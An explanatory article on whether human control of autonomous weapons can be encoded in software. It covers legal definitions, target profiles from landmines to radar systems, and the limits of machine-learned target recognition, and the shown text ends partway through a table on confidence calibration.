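# Whether human control of autonomous weapons can be fully encoded in software

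## What autonomous weapons are and what encoding human control would mean

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it does not choose the specific missile, vehicle or person it will hit. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and its software compares the measurements with a stored description of a type of target, called a target profile. A match triggers the strike. Armed forces have used such weapons for more than forty years, mostly against incoming missiles and other clearly military objects. Advances in sensors and machine learning are now expanding the types of targets these weapons can strike and the environments they can work in.

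Human control is the set of human and technical measures by which people keep a weapon's effects in line with their intent and with the law. With a rifle, much of that control happens just before the shot, when a soldier looks at someone and decides whether to fire. With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that decision for each target, so the commander (the person who decides on the attack and answers for it) has to rely on choices that people made earlier. Some of those choices are about where and when to activate the weapon, and many are built into its software. An operator (the person who sets up, activates or supervises the weapon) may still be able to intervene while it runs. Fully encoding human control would mean writing all of it into the software beforehand, so that people need to add nothing after activation.

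### The Phalanx

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. It entered production in 1978 and service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the system searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and then assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement.

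People are still involved in the use of defensive guns such as the Phalanx. Engineers decided in advance which radar returns would count as a threat, and a crew decides when to switch the gun to automatic mode. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Operators of guns like the Phalanx can cancel or suspend an attack.

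The Phalanx is also an easy case. A missile closing on a warship is always a military object, and few civilians are near it, so a description of its course and speed leaves out little that matters. Aircraft are harder because an airliner can also match a description based on course and speed.

A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous. The ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons because, once laid, they go off in response to whatever presses on them. Its more complex examples include some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a matching target.

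### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense, the ICRC and a group of government experts at the United Nations have each defined autonomous weapons, and their definitions agree on the core. The US policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", where engaging a target means applying force to it (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so it covers a supervised Phalanx. The original 2012 text, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, had "a human operator". The current version omits "human", but Sari points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no difference.

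US definitions distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes the US definitions as based mainly on the operator's role. Technical sophistication does not determine the category, so a crude mine can be autonomous and a very sophisticated missile semi-autonomous.

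The ICRC's definition uses the same two verbs, "select and engage", and adds that information from sensors triggers the force, based on a generalised target profile. It also makes explicit that the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck", nor exactly when or where, which the Pentagon's wording only implies.

The UN group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and it adopted its definition by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, quotes the definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Neither of the other two definitions mentions loss of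 life. That requirement may exclude fewer systems than it seems to. According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September meeting, the Chair explained that the test is what a system is capable of doing, regardless of what it was built for. A gun would not fall outside the definition merely because its main job is to shoot down missiles.

The Chair also said that a weapon is not autonomous merely because it attacks a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, that the people planning the attack have determined themselves. It is autonomous if they give it a category of targets and the system determines which objects within that category to strike.

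All three definitions therefore depend on the word "select", and Sari finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. A person chooses the category, say a type of armoured vehicle, and the machine finds an instance of it. If "selection" covers both steps, it is partly human even when the weapon is fully autonomous. If it covers only the machine's step, selection is fully automatic, but only because the definition excludes the person's choice. Much of the later disagreement about whether software can encode human control starts from these two ways of describing the same event.

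Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is not autonomous merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that someone has already defined. The definition also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people but apply no force themselves. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reads the UN group's draft wording as excluding these systems too.

The boundary of a weapon system is less clear than it may seem, however. Earlier UN drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text requires only that they operate together. Sari observes that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the units that spot a target, validate it and fire may change from one strike to the next, so it may be impossible to list the weapon's components in advance. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further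 and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. It responds to a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. This uncertainty is a practical difficulty for anyone hoping to write human control into a weapon's software, because they first have to identify that software.

### What the law asks of an attacker

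Three rules of the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, govern whom and what people may attack.

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
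- Precautions: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to check that what they are about to attack is a lawful target (the duty of target verification) and calling off an attack when it becomes clear that it is not.

The rules build on one another. As Sari notes, the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so an attacker has to verify the target before weighing the civilian harm.

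Some of this looks easier to encode in software than the rest. Warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, and they tend to look the same from day to day. A school or a bridge becomes a military objective only through how an enemy uses it or intends to use it, and the signs of that are, in the ICRC's words, "nuanced, context-dependent cues". People are harder still, because a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection at once. Judging whether expected civilian harm is "excessive" means weighing it against the anticipated military advantage, and nobody measures the two in the same unit.

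Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty of precautions, places that duty on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. The ICRC concludes that human beings must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine process. Whether this conclusion follows is one of the main disputes in the field. A rule can bind a person without specifying which tools they use to comply, so a commander who relies on a well-tested program might still be complying.

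### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it called for such control "over individual attacks". Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, and the political scientist Heather Roff set out the reasoning in a 2016 briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The briefing starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding what is happening, does not exercise substantive control.

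The premise that pressing a button is not enough for human control rules out keeping a person at a console for appearances. It also implies that at least part of real control must come from what the person knows, how the machine behaves and what others did beforehand. Roff and Moyes think of technology as "a tool for translating user intent into outcomes in a particular context", and they name four elements of control over it: the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent; the user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; people should act in time and there should be a capacity for timely intervention; and someone should be accountable. Predictability and reliability are largely properties of the machine, while accountability belongs to people. Intervention could involve either, since the briefing allows that another system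 or process, and not only a human, might provide it.

States disagree about what "meaningful human control" means partly because its promoters deliberately left it open. Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still have to work out which form of control is necessary. This made the phrase easy to support but hard to write into a treaty. The term "individual attacks" is also indefinite. An attack can involve many uses of force against many objects, and no rule fixes how close together in space or time they must be. If a weapon searches for vehicles across a wide area for six hours, a government could call the whole operation one attack, and a single human decision would then cover all of it. Roff and Moyes anticipated this and insisted on human control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement.

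Frank Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues that a binding rule is difficult because it needs new diplomatic language and because states are reluctant to give up the military value of autonomy. American policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The UN's group of governmental experts has been discussing the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025. A year later, just before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that it reads such wording as neither setting a new legal standard nor requiring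 constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

The choice between "judgement" and "control" may matter more than the adjectives attached to them. A commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, while "control" suggests something that lasts as long as the weapon is active.

### Splitting the question

Roff and Moyes left several points for negotiation, including "To what extent can aspects of 'human control' be programmed into autonomous technologies?" The word "aspects" fits because human control includes different kinds of things, and software may be able to encode some of them but not others. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to attack enemy tanks in a valley for one hour.

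A commander might want an autonomous weapon to strike only tanks, stay inside a particular valley, stop after an hour and perhaps fire no more than four times. Each of these limits is a condition on what the machine does. Any difficulty in writing them as code lies in whether the conditions in the program match what the commander has in mind.

Whoever decided on the attack concluded that the tanks are lawful targets, that destroying them is worth the danger to the farm beside the road, and that now is the time to do it. A program might contain those conclusions, a procedure that imitates the reasoning behind them, or instructions to hold fire when the facts no longer support them. It is not obvious that any of these would put the judgement itself into code, or that the law requires this.

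Code may capture only part of the relationship between a weapon and the commander responsible for it. The commander should understand roughly what the weapon will do where it is used, be able to stop it, and answer for what it hits. Engineers can build a stop command and a clear display, but whether the commander understands the display and knows when to give the command also depends on the commander.

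The answers can differ. A weapon might stay within its assigned valley and hour even though the commander misunderstands what it will identify as a tank. A well-trained crew might also be supervising a weapon with badly written limits.

Some people argue that human control is complete when the software faithfully carries out decisions people have made. Others argue that control always requires people to do something when the weapon is used, however good the software is.

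## How a target becomes a pattern that sensors can match

Before software can carry out a decision to strike tanks, someone has to describe a tank in terms that a sensor can measure. Richard Moyes examines this step in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019). He divides an autonomous weapon's operation into three stages: sensors take readings, a machine compares them with the target profile, and the weapon applies force if they match. The process runs inside an "envelope" of time and space, which for the commander hunting tanks would be one hour and one valley.

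Moyes calls this the "sensor-analysis-force process", and he proposed it partly to avoid a dispute over terms. Some governments wanted to discuss only future weapons that would reason about their own goals, and to exclude existing "automatic" weapons because they considered them more predictable. Moyes replied that both kinds turn sensor data into force without a person intervening, so it makes sense to describe what they share before distinguishing between them.

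### "Where and when" or "what"

With a traditional gun, an artillery shell or an aircraft bomb, a person chooses where and when to apply force because they believe the target will be there. Moyes describes these weapons as applying force to a "where and when". Computers may help with the aiming, and faulty intelligence, mechanical failure or other problems can still make the strike go wrong. The target can be anything that has a location. A commander can shell a house because an informant said that enemy officers meet there, without anyone having to write down how that house differs from the one next door.

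Some weapons apply force to things that match a description. People choose the type of target, the area and the period, and sensor readings then determine exactly when and where the weapon applies force. Examples include landmines, naval mines, missile defences, some guided missiles and some anti-tank munitions. Moyes, like the ICRC, distinguishes these from missiles that home on a target someone has already chosen.

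Using descriptions of targets lets armed forces strike vehicles whose position they do not know, cover ground that an enemy may or may not cross, and react faster than a crew could. But the reasons for the attack then have to take a form that sensors can measure, such as weight, heat or radar reflection. Sensors cannot measure what an informant said about a house. Someone could convert that information into map coordinates, but the weapon would then be striking a "where and when" instead of matching a description.

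### The landmine

A landmine is about the simplest weapon of this kind. In Moyes's example of an antipersonnel mine, the pressure plate is the sensor, a spring performs the analysis by giving way under a large enough load, and the explosion is the force. The target profile is "weight greater than 10kg", and the stiffness of the spring sets it without any software.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an antipersonnel mine by its purpose. The definition, quoted in Landmine Monitor, the yearly report of the campaign against these weapons, covers any mine "designed to be exploded by" a person's presence, nearness or touch. But the mine's spring responds to pressure, whatever the source. According to ICBL-CMC's *What is a Landmine?* (2023), animals set off mines too, and a child's footstep works as well as a soldier's. The soldiers who laid the mine presumably meant it for enemy combatants, and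 10 kg of pressure matches that narrower category even less well than it matches "a person".

Anti-vehicle mines have a higher threshold and more explosive. The threshold is usually given as 150 kg, but models vary, and *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021) mentions thresholds as low as 30 to 50 kg. Even 150 kg does not reliably exclude people on foot, because a running person presses down on the plate with more than their own weight. *Mines Other than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2012), from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, cites Loughborough University measurements in which an eight-year-old boy weighing 30 kg exerted the equivalent of 146 kg when running downhill, and a running man could exert 213 kg. Moyes also quotes a press report that a child can exceed 150 kg by skipping.

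Civilian vehicles fit an anti-vehicle mine's target profile at any speed. GICHD describes how growing prosperity in north-western Cambodia allowed more farmers to use tractors, which set off deeply buried mines where people had walked safely for years. Some of the tractors were carrying ten or more people. By 2015, 89% of the country's anti-vehicle mine incidents involved tractors or heavy ploughs, according to Mänsklig Säkerhet's *Anti-vehicle mines*. The mines still had the same profile as when soldiers laid them, but tractors were now driving over them.

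GICHD and SIPRI's *Global Mapping and Analysis of Anti-Vehicle Mine Incidents in 2018* (2019) counted 569 casualties from known or suspected anti-vehicle mines that year, 53% of them civilians. For mines and unexploded ordnance of all kinds, ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. Neither percentage is a rate of false matches (things that fit the profile but that nobody intended to strike), because the figures count casualties rather than detonations, and the larger total includes casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode when they landed.

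The treaty allows anti-vehicle mines, but Landmine Monitor notes an exception for those with fuses so sensitive that they function like antipersonnel mines. To apply that exception, an inspector has to find out what sets the mine off, not just what its maker says it is for.

### Heat, sound and radar

Profiles in more sophisticated weapons work on the same principle with better sensors. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) traces target recognition software back to the 1970s and reports that its basic method had not changed since. The software checks whether a signature matches a template in a stored library. Most systems that used it could recognise only large, well-defined military objects, typically identifying tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by sound. Of the 154 systems with some automated targeting in SIPRI's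 survey, 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Profiles learned from examples were still experimental at the time.

The BONUS artillery shell, a Swedish and French design, identifies targets by heat and shape. It releases two small munitions above the target area, which spin as they descend and scan the ground with infrared and laser sensors. When one detects a vehicle that matches its programmable database, it fires a metal slug down through the roof. A legal commentary that Moyes quotes says that BONUS and similar munitions find objects whose heat and shape resemble those of certain military vehicles, typically armoured ones, but do not distinguish military objectives from civilian objects. The commentary adds that no outsider seems to know how thoroughly anyone has compared these profiles with vehicles in common civilian use.

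A target profile based on sound can be very loose or very tight. The first acoustic mines, which the German navy laid in the Thames Estuary in October 1940, had two settings. On one, the propeller noise of any passing ship would set them off, and on the other, only a large ship's would. Neither setting could distinguish a large warship from a large merchant ship. By contrast, Moyes describes a system programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match.

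Radar profiles often combine several conditions. Minor and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system that looks for a certain radar signature moving at a certain speed in a certain direction. Each added condition excludes some objects that meet the others, which is one reason these weapons cause relatively few problems. They have still hit civilian aircraft because the aircraft also matched the profile. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy, which search for radar signals from the air, carry a further risk because new objects can enter the area while they circle.

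All of these are proxy features, measurable traits that stand in for the one that matters legally. How well a proxy works depends on how many civilian objects share it. Hardly any civilian vehicles have the height and outline of a tank, but every lorry has a hot engine. Even a good proxy covers only part of what the law requires. SIPRI observes that the weapons in its survey applied the rule of distinction only crudely, by not firing at anything that failed to match. They could not detect whether civilians were standing next to a matching object.

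### Narrow and loose profiles

Moyes writes that "the target profile is always only an approximation of intent". Some of the mismatch arises in design, when engineers replace a human idea such as "enemy armoured vehicle" with a pattern of signals. More arises in use, when the weapon compares that pattern with what its sensors detect. A tank may have a cold engine or a tarpaulin over its turret, and a lorry may carry a load that changes its outline. Moyes expects unintended results to become more likely the longer a weapon runs and the more varied the objects it encounters.

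Engineers can move the boundary of a profile, but reducing one kind of error usually increases another. Suppose the software scores each vehicle for its resemblance to the stored pattern and counts any score above a cut-off as a match. Tanks tend to score higher than lorries, but the two groups overlap. Raising the cut-off reduces the number of lorries that match, but the software then misses more tanks that are muddy or seen from an odd angle. Lowering it has the opposite effect. No cut-off eliminates both errors while the groups overlap, so reducing both requires a different or additional feature that separates the groups more cleanly.

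Some features cannot separate the groups at any setting. Raising the threshold of anti-vehicle mines from 150 kg to 300 kg would probably spare most people on foot, but not the Cambodian farmers, because a tractor can weigh more than a military jeep. Weight alone cannot distinguish the two vehicles, however carefully the software is written.

Which error matters more depends on the mission. A ship's crew facing a missile may accept a looser profile because one missed target could sink them. In a street full of civilian traffic, missing a tank may be acceptable if it means fewer wrong strikes. The cut-off in a program therefore reflects somebody's judgment about how to weigh military gain against danger to civilians, whether or not the commander knows what that judgment was.

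### The same profile in two places

The following figures are invented. A profile based on engine heat matches 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones. An army uses it on a supply road with 20 military and 180 civilian vehicles. On average it produces 18 correct matches (90% of 20) and 9 false ones (5% of 180), so a third of the matches are civilian.

The army then uses the same weapon in a town with 5 military and 195 civilian vehicles. On average, it makes 4.5 correct matches and 9.75 false ones, so about 68% of the matches are civilian. The code recognises each kind of vehicle as well as before, and only the mix of traffic has changed.

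If the profile matches a share *s* of *M* military vehicles and a share *f* of *C* civilian vehicles, civilian vehicles make up *fC* / (*sM* + *fC*) of all matches. False matches outnumber correct ones when there are more than *s*/*f* civilian vehicles for each military one. For this profile, that threshold is 0.90/0.05, or 18. The road has 9 civilian vehicles for each military one and the town has 39, so false matches outnumber correct ones only in the town.

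The table adds a narrower and a looser version of the profile, also invented.

| Profile (military / civilian vehicles matched) | Road: correct and false matches | Road: civilian share | Town: correct and false matches | Town: civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (70% / 1%) | 14 and 1.8 | 11% | 3.5 and 1.95 | 36% |
| Original (90% / 5%) | 18 and 9 | 33% | 4.5 and 9.75 | 68% |
| Loose (98% / 15%) | 19.6 and 27 | 58% | 4.9 and 29.25 | 86% |

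Narrowing the profile greatly reduces the civilian share of matches in both places, but more military vehicles then fail to match. The narrow profile in the town still gives a slightly higher civilian share than the original profile on the road. Moving the weapon from the road to the town therefore cancels out the benefit of a fivefold reduction in the rate of false matches.

The calculation counts matches, but a weapon may run out of ammunition before it can strike everything that matches. If it has a single shot and is equally likely to meet any matching vehicle first, a weapon using the original profile would hit a military vehicle two times in three on the road and less than one time in three in the town. Moyes likewise notes that for a weapon that strikes once, the chance of any military advantage depends on how many civilian vehicles are around. The example also assumes that the 5%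 rate stays constant, but SIPRI reports that false detections rise significantly in bad weather and against a cluttered background, so a town might well increase the rate as well as the number of civilian vehicles.

A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to who will get hurt. In 2003 Russia told other governments that the fuses of modern anti-vehicle mines could classify their target with a probability above 0.95, a claim that Moyes records in a note. But if only farmers still use a road, every detonation there is a false match, however accurate the fuse is.

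On the invented road, the weapon leaves 171 of the 180 civilian vehicles alone, which an unguided barrage would not do. Some governments argue that more advanced profiles will make weapons more precise and so reduce civilian harm. Elizabeth Minor answers that precision alone does not reduce harm, and that the outcome depends on how people use the weapon and what it is compared with. The profile probably saves lives if the army would otherwise have shelled the road, but if the army would otherwise have held its fire because of the traffic, the profile has made possible an attack that kills civilians.

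Testers can measure the 90% and the 5% in advance, but not the 20 and the 180, which is a problem for encoding human control in software. A programmer can confine the weapon to the supply road, but that limit helps only if someone knows what is driving there that day and that lorries match the profile. Moyes suggests that where a profile may capture both civilian and military objects, a rule could forbid users to activate the weapon among a mixture of the two, or require them to keep civilians out.

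### Profiles of people

Moyes would ban profiles of people outright. Maya Brehm sets out the case for a ban in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019). Some of her objections are about who gets hit, while others are about how the weapon kills and apply even when the target is lawful.

The gap between profile and intent is wider for people than for vehicles. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons in SIPRI's survey that used recognition software on people, and the software could establish only that the target was human. The law, however, allows attacks only on members of the armed forces, people with a continuous combat role in an armed group, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not establish that a person is a lawful target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. In case of doubt the law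 presumes that a person is protected, so the sensors would have to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption.

SIPRI found one weapon that partly addressed the problem of recognizing soldiers who surrender or are wounded. The SGR-A1, a now-retired Samsung sentry gun, could detect arms raised in surrender. Engineers can evidently encode some signs of surrender. If a gun detects a surrender by mistake, it holds its fire unnecessarily, which does not harm civilians. But the law also protects unconscious soldiers, who cannot raise their arms.

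Target profiles can also be biased, because a designer who cannot measure combatant status may fall back on traits such as age or sex. Moyes cites a 2012 New York Times report that the US government, when counting drone strike casualties, treated all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. A presidential aide called this description a "wild oversimplification". Moyes worries that officials willing to classify the dead by such markers might also accept them for choosing targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) warns that a system might treat disabled civilians' assistive devices as a sign of a threat.

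Even perfect recognition would not answer Brehm's other objections. A weapon that targets people by matching a profile kills them as sources of certain signals, which Stop Killer Robots calls "digital dehumanisation". This applies to soldiers as much as to civilians. A soldier looking at an enemy may decide not to shoot, even when the law allows it, but nobody can make that choice unless someone considers the individual at the time. Afterwards, it may be impossible to give the family any reason for the death except that the person matched the profile.

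This does not obviously set profiles apart from older weapons, since an artillery shell also kills people whom nobody has looked at. Moyes says he objects to profiles meant to identify people, which is different from objecting to every weapon that harms them. Whoever orders the shelling has also at least judged that the enemy is there. But that judgement may be no more specific than "there are enemy soldiers in that wood", and a commander who activates a sentry gun facing the same wood could have made it too. Those who make the dignity argument have to explain why the sentry gun's sensor makes the death worse. Brehm's best answer is probably that a person loses the chance to hold back, though an artillery gunner's distance from the wood removes much of that chance as well.

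Brehm also describes how defenders of such profiles might reply, and she rejects each reply.

One option is to clear the area. If no civilians can enter, even a weapon whose profile matches every human being will not strike a civilian, which amounts to setting *C* to zero in the formula above. Moyes concedes that existing law might permit profiles of people in such conditions, and perhaps only then. The rules that require armed forces to fence, mark and monitor certain minefields are a precedent. However, clearing the area does not protect a wounded soldier inside it, and fences decay and guards flee. Brehm's main worry is that people inside the zone may have to show that they are not targets, although the law requires the attacker to show that they are.

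Another reply is that better technology will be able to recognise civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight. Brehm dismisses this as an imaginary "techno-fix" because she thinks these legal categories require judgement in context. Her dismissal seems too quick for categories with a visible sign, as the SGR-A1 suggests. Her argument is much stronger for membership of an armed group, because a person's role in an organisation may not show in how they look or move at a given moment, and then a better camera would not reveal it.

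Others would accept a narrow ban. According to Brehm, a German army position paper of October 2019 would prohibit only weapons that are intended primarily for lethal force against people and that meet several other conditions, such as being able to learn. Weapons for use against vehicles or aircraft would remain legal, as would weapons with several purposes and those that injure without killing. Brehm objects that this ban would be too narrow, because tanks and aircraft have people inside them and many of her objections to profiles of people also apply to profiles of objects. She accepts, however, that some profiles of objects may be justifiable in limited circumstances.

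The ICRC called in 2021 for ruling out the use of autonomous weapons against people, and Stop Killer Robots records that Austria and Palestine are among the states that have proposed a prohibition. Most states have already given up one weapon triggered by a profile of people, the antipersonnel mine, and 162 countries are now bound by the Mine Ban Treaty. But ABC News reports that Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left the treaty, citing regional security, and that Ukraine has suspended it, which the treaty does not allow.

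## Target recognition learned from data

Engineers chose the spring in a landmine and the heat and shape templates in a BONUS shell, and they could explain what they had chosen. With machine learning, they collect examples of what a weapon should and should not strike, and an algorithm finds a pattern that separates the two. In 2017 SIPRI still described target profiles learned this way as experimental. Researchers from arms makers including Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt have since jointly tested learned recognition on footage of tanks and howitzers, as Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues report in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026).

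The usual tool is a neural network, a formula with millions or even billions of adjustable numbers that turns an image or a radar signal into a score for each type of object. During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores with labels that people have given the examples, such as "T-72 tank", and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the scores closer to the labels. After many rounds, the engineers fix the numbers. The target profile is then any sensor data that push the score for a target class above a cut-off. Nobody has written this profile down, so the only record of it is the network's numbers.

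### What people still choose

People decide which training examples to gather, within the limits of cost and access. Building *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public collection of radar images of 40 types of vehicle, involved hiring vehicles and sites, applying for airspace, dealing with the weather, placing the vehicles and checking the data. A network trained on such a collection gets no examples from the places and seasons that nobody recorded.

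People also choose the classes. Liezenga and colleagues put tanks, howitzers, cars and vans into a single class, "vehicle", to match the civilian data they were using. They note that a human operator would then have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues used 18 military classes. A network that can output only those 18 classes will assign one of them to a school bus, unless the score is low enough for the software to reject it.

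Labels can cause a less obvious problem. Suppose people label pickup trucks "military" when they know that fighters were using them. That use matters legally, but it may not be visible in the picture. If it isn't, the algorithm may learn to predict the label from something else that correlates with it, such as the type of road or the time of day.

Finally, someone sets the cut-off score, trading missed targets against false matches as in a hand-written profile. None of these choices determines which image features will raise the score.

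### Recognising the field instead of the tank

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested software that recognizes vehicles in these pictures mainly on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, and neural networks now identify about 99% of them correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a dataset that covers several kinds of terrain, the figure was 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing.

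The background had become a proxy for the vehicle. Presumably each vehicle's images shared some quirk of the ground or the recording session, so the software could identify the vehicle from the background. Researchers had pointed this out for MSTAR as early as 2004, but the high scores still looked like evidence that software could recognise tanks.

This experiment does not prove that a network shown the whole image relies on the ground, because Shaya trained a separate network on the blanked images. Shaya got better evidence by training networks on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then testing them at a factory, in urban scenes and in woodland. Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Networks trained and tested on only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings reached 30.8% in the new places. The background, which had helped in the old terrain, therefore lowered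 accuracy in the new one. But most of the drop remained without it, so something about the vehicles' own radar images must also have changed.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. On this account, someone knows that a person is a civilian only if they would not believe it if it were false. A network that correctly identifies a tank from the field around it fails this test, because it would give the same answer if a lorry stood there.

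Hand-written profiles use proxies too, but an engineer who picks engine heat knows that lorries have hot engines and can warn the commander. With a learned profile, there may be nobody who can give that warning. Moyes points out that people may be unable to determine which characteristics trigger recognition, and that a false match may not resemble the target in any way a person would notice.

Learned profiles can still be partly inspected, however. Researchers can change one part of an image and see whether the network's answer changes. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) swapped pieces of one ship for pieces of another in photographs of 26 types of vessel. Ships of different types often have similar hulls and differ mostly in their superstructure, such as a bulk carrier's cranes. Yet about 46% of the network's measured sensitivity was to the hull. When the hull and superstructure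 indicated different types, the network tended to follow the superstructure, so its reliance on the hull was only partial. Tests like this can check whether a network relies on a suspected part of the image, but someone first has to think of the right part to swap.

### How far accuracy falls

A new viewing angle also greatly reduces accuracy. Shaya varied the radar's downward angle while keeping the amount of training data constant. Networks trained at a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

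An army's image library would probably cover most vehicles from most angles, with some gaps. Shaya imitated this by giving the network images of only 30 of the 40 vehicle types at the new angle. With a 45-degree difference in angle, accuracy on the ten missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the network had no images of any type at the new angle. The network labelled 89.5% of the images of missing types as one of the other 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the appearance of that angle with those types. Accuracy on those 30 was 68.6%, so a user who checked only them would have seen little sign of the problem.

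Shaya's 40 vehicle types are all civilian, but the result matters for weapons. An army is likely to have many more images of enemy armour than of local tractors. If the same effect holds, the software would tend to classify a tractor seen from an unfamiliar angle as something in its library, which is mostly armour.

Testing two networks only on clear pictures can fail to show which will do better in snow. Van Woerden and colleagues, at the Dutch research institute TNO, collected about 50 pictures of each of 18 military vehicles and covered parts of the test pictures with simulated snow. They compared a general-purpose network, which had learned from internet images and captions, with a version whose final layer they had trained on 16 pictures of each vehicle. On clear pictures, the extra training raised accuracy from 55.6% to 84.0%. With snow covering 30% of the picture, the specially trained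 version scored 43.1% and the general-purpose network 49.1%.

Retraining the whole network gave 93.3% accuracy on clear pictures and did at least as well as the general-purpose version at every level of snow. Larger networks also coped better. The largest, with no training on these vehicles, scored 88.5% on clear pictures and kept an average of 71% of that accuracy across all levels of snow cover, compared with 47% for the smallest network in the same family. The loss of accuracy therefore depends partly on how engineers build and train a network, and better methods may reduce it further, though not every advance helps. Shaya also tested a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background more than a network first trained on photographs did, and it scored 16.8% on new terrain.

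Liezenga and colleagues tested the largest change, from civilian training data to a military setting. They ran eight families of widely used detectors, none of them trained on military images, on 3,316 frames filmed at a military site in France and near a test facility in snowy Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell tanks from vans. They were scored by average precision, which combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The best detector reached 29.3%, and under a stricter version of the measure, none got above 10% on small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved results on the aerial views but worsened them on views from the ground.

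These figures somewhat understate how well the detectors performed. Some scored lower because they drew a box around a tank but left out the gun barrel, which hardly matters if the aim is to find the tank. An army also wouldn't field a network that had never been trained on military images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on such images is still crucial, and few are publicly available.

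### What a score of 0.95 means

A network gives an object a score for each class, such as "tank", and the scores add up to 1. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that these scores only have the mathematical form of probabilities, and that networks are often overconfident. A score of 0.95 for "tank" therefore does not necessarily mean there is a 95% chance that the object is a tank.

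A network is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy. For example, it correctly identifies 95% of the objects it scores at 0.95. In the following hypothetical example, a network is perfectly calibrated in testing, and an army then uses it in a different place.

| Score | Number of detections | Correct in testing | Correct in the new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 190 (95%) | 130 (65%) |
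| 0.70 | 100 | 70 (70%) | 50 (50%) |

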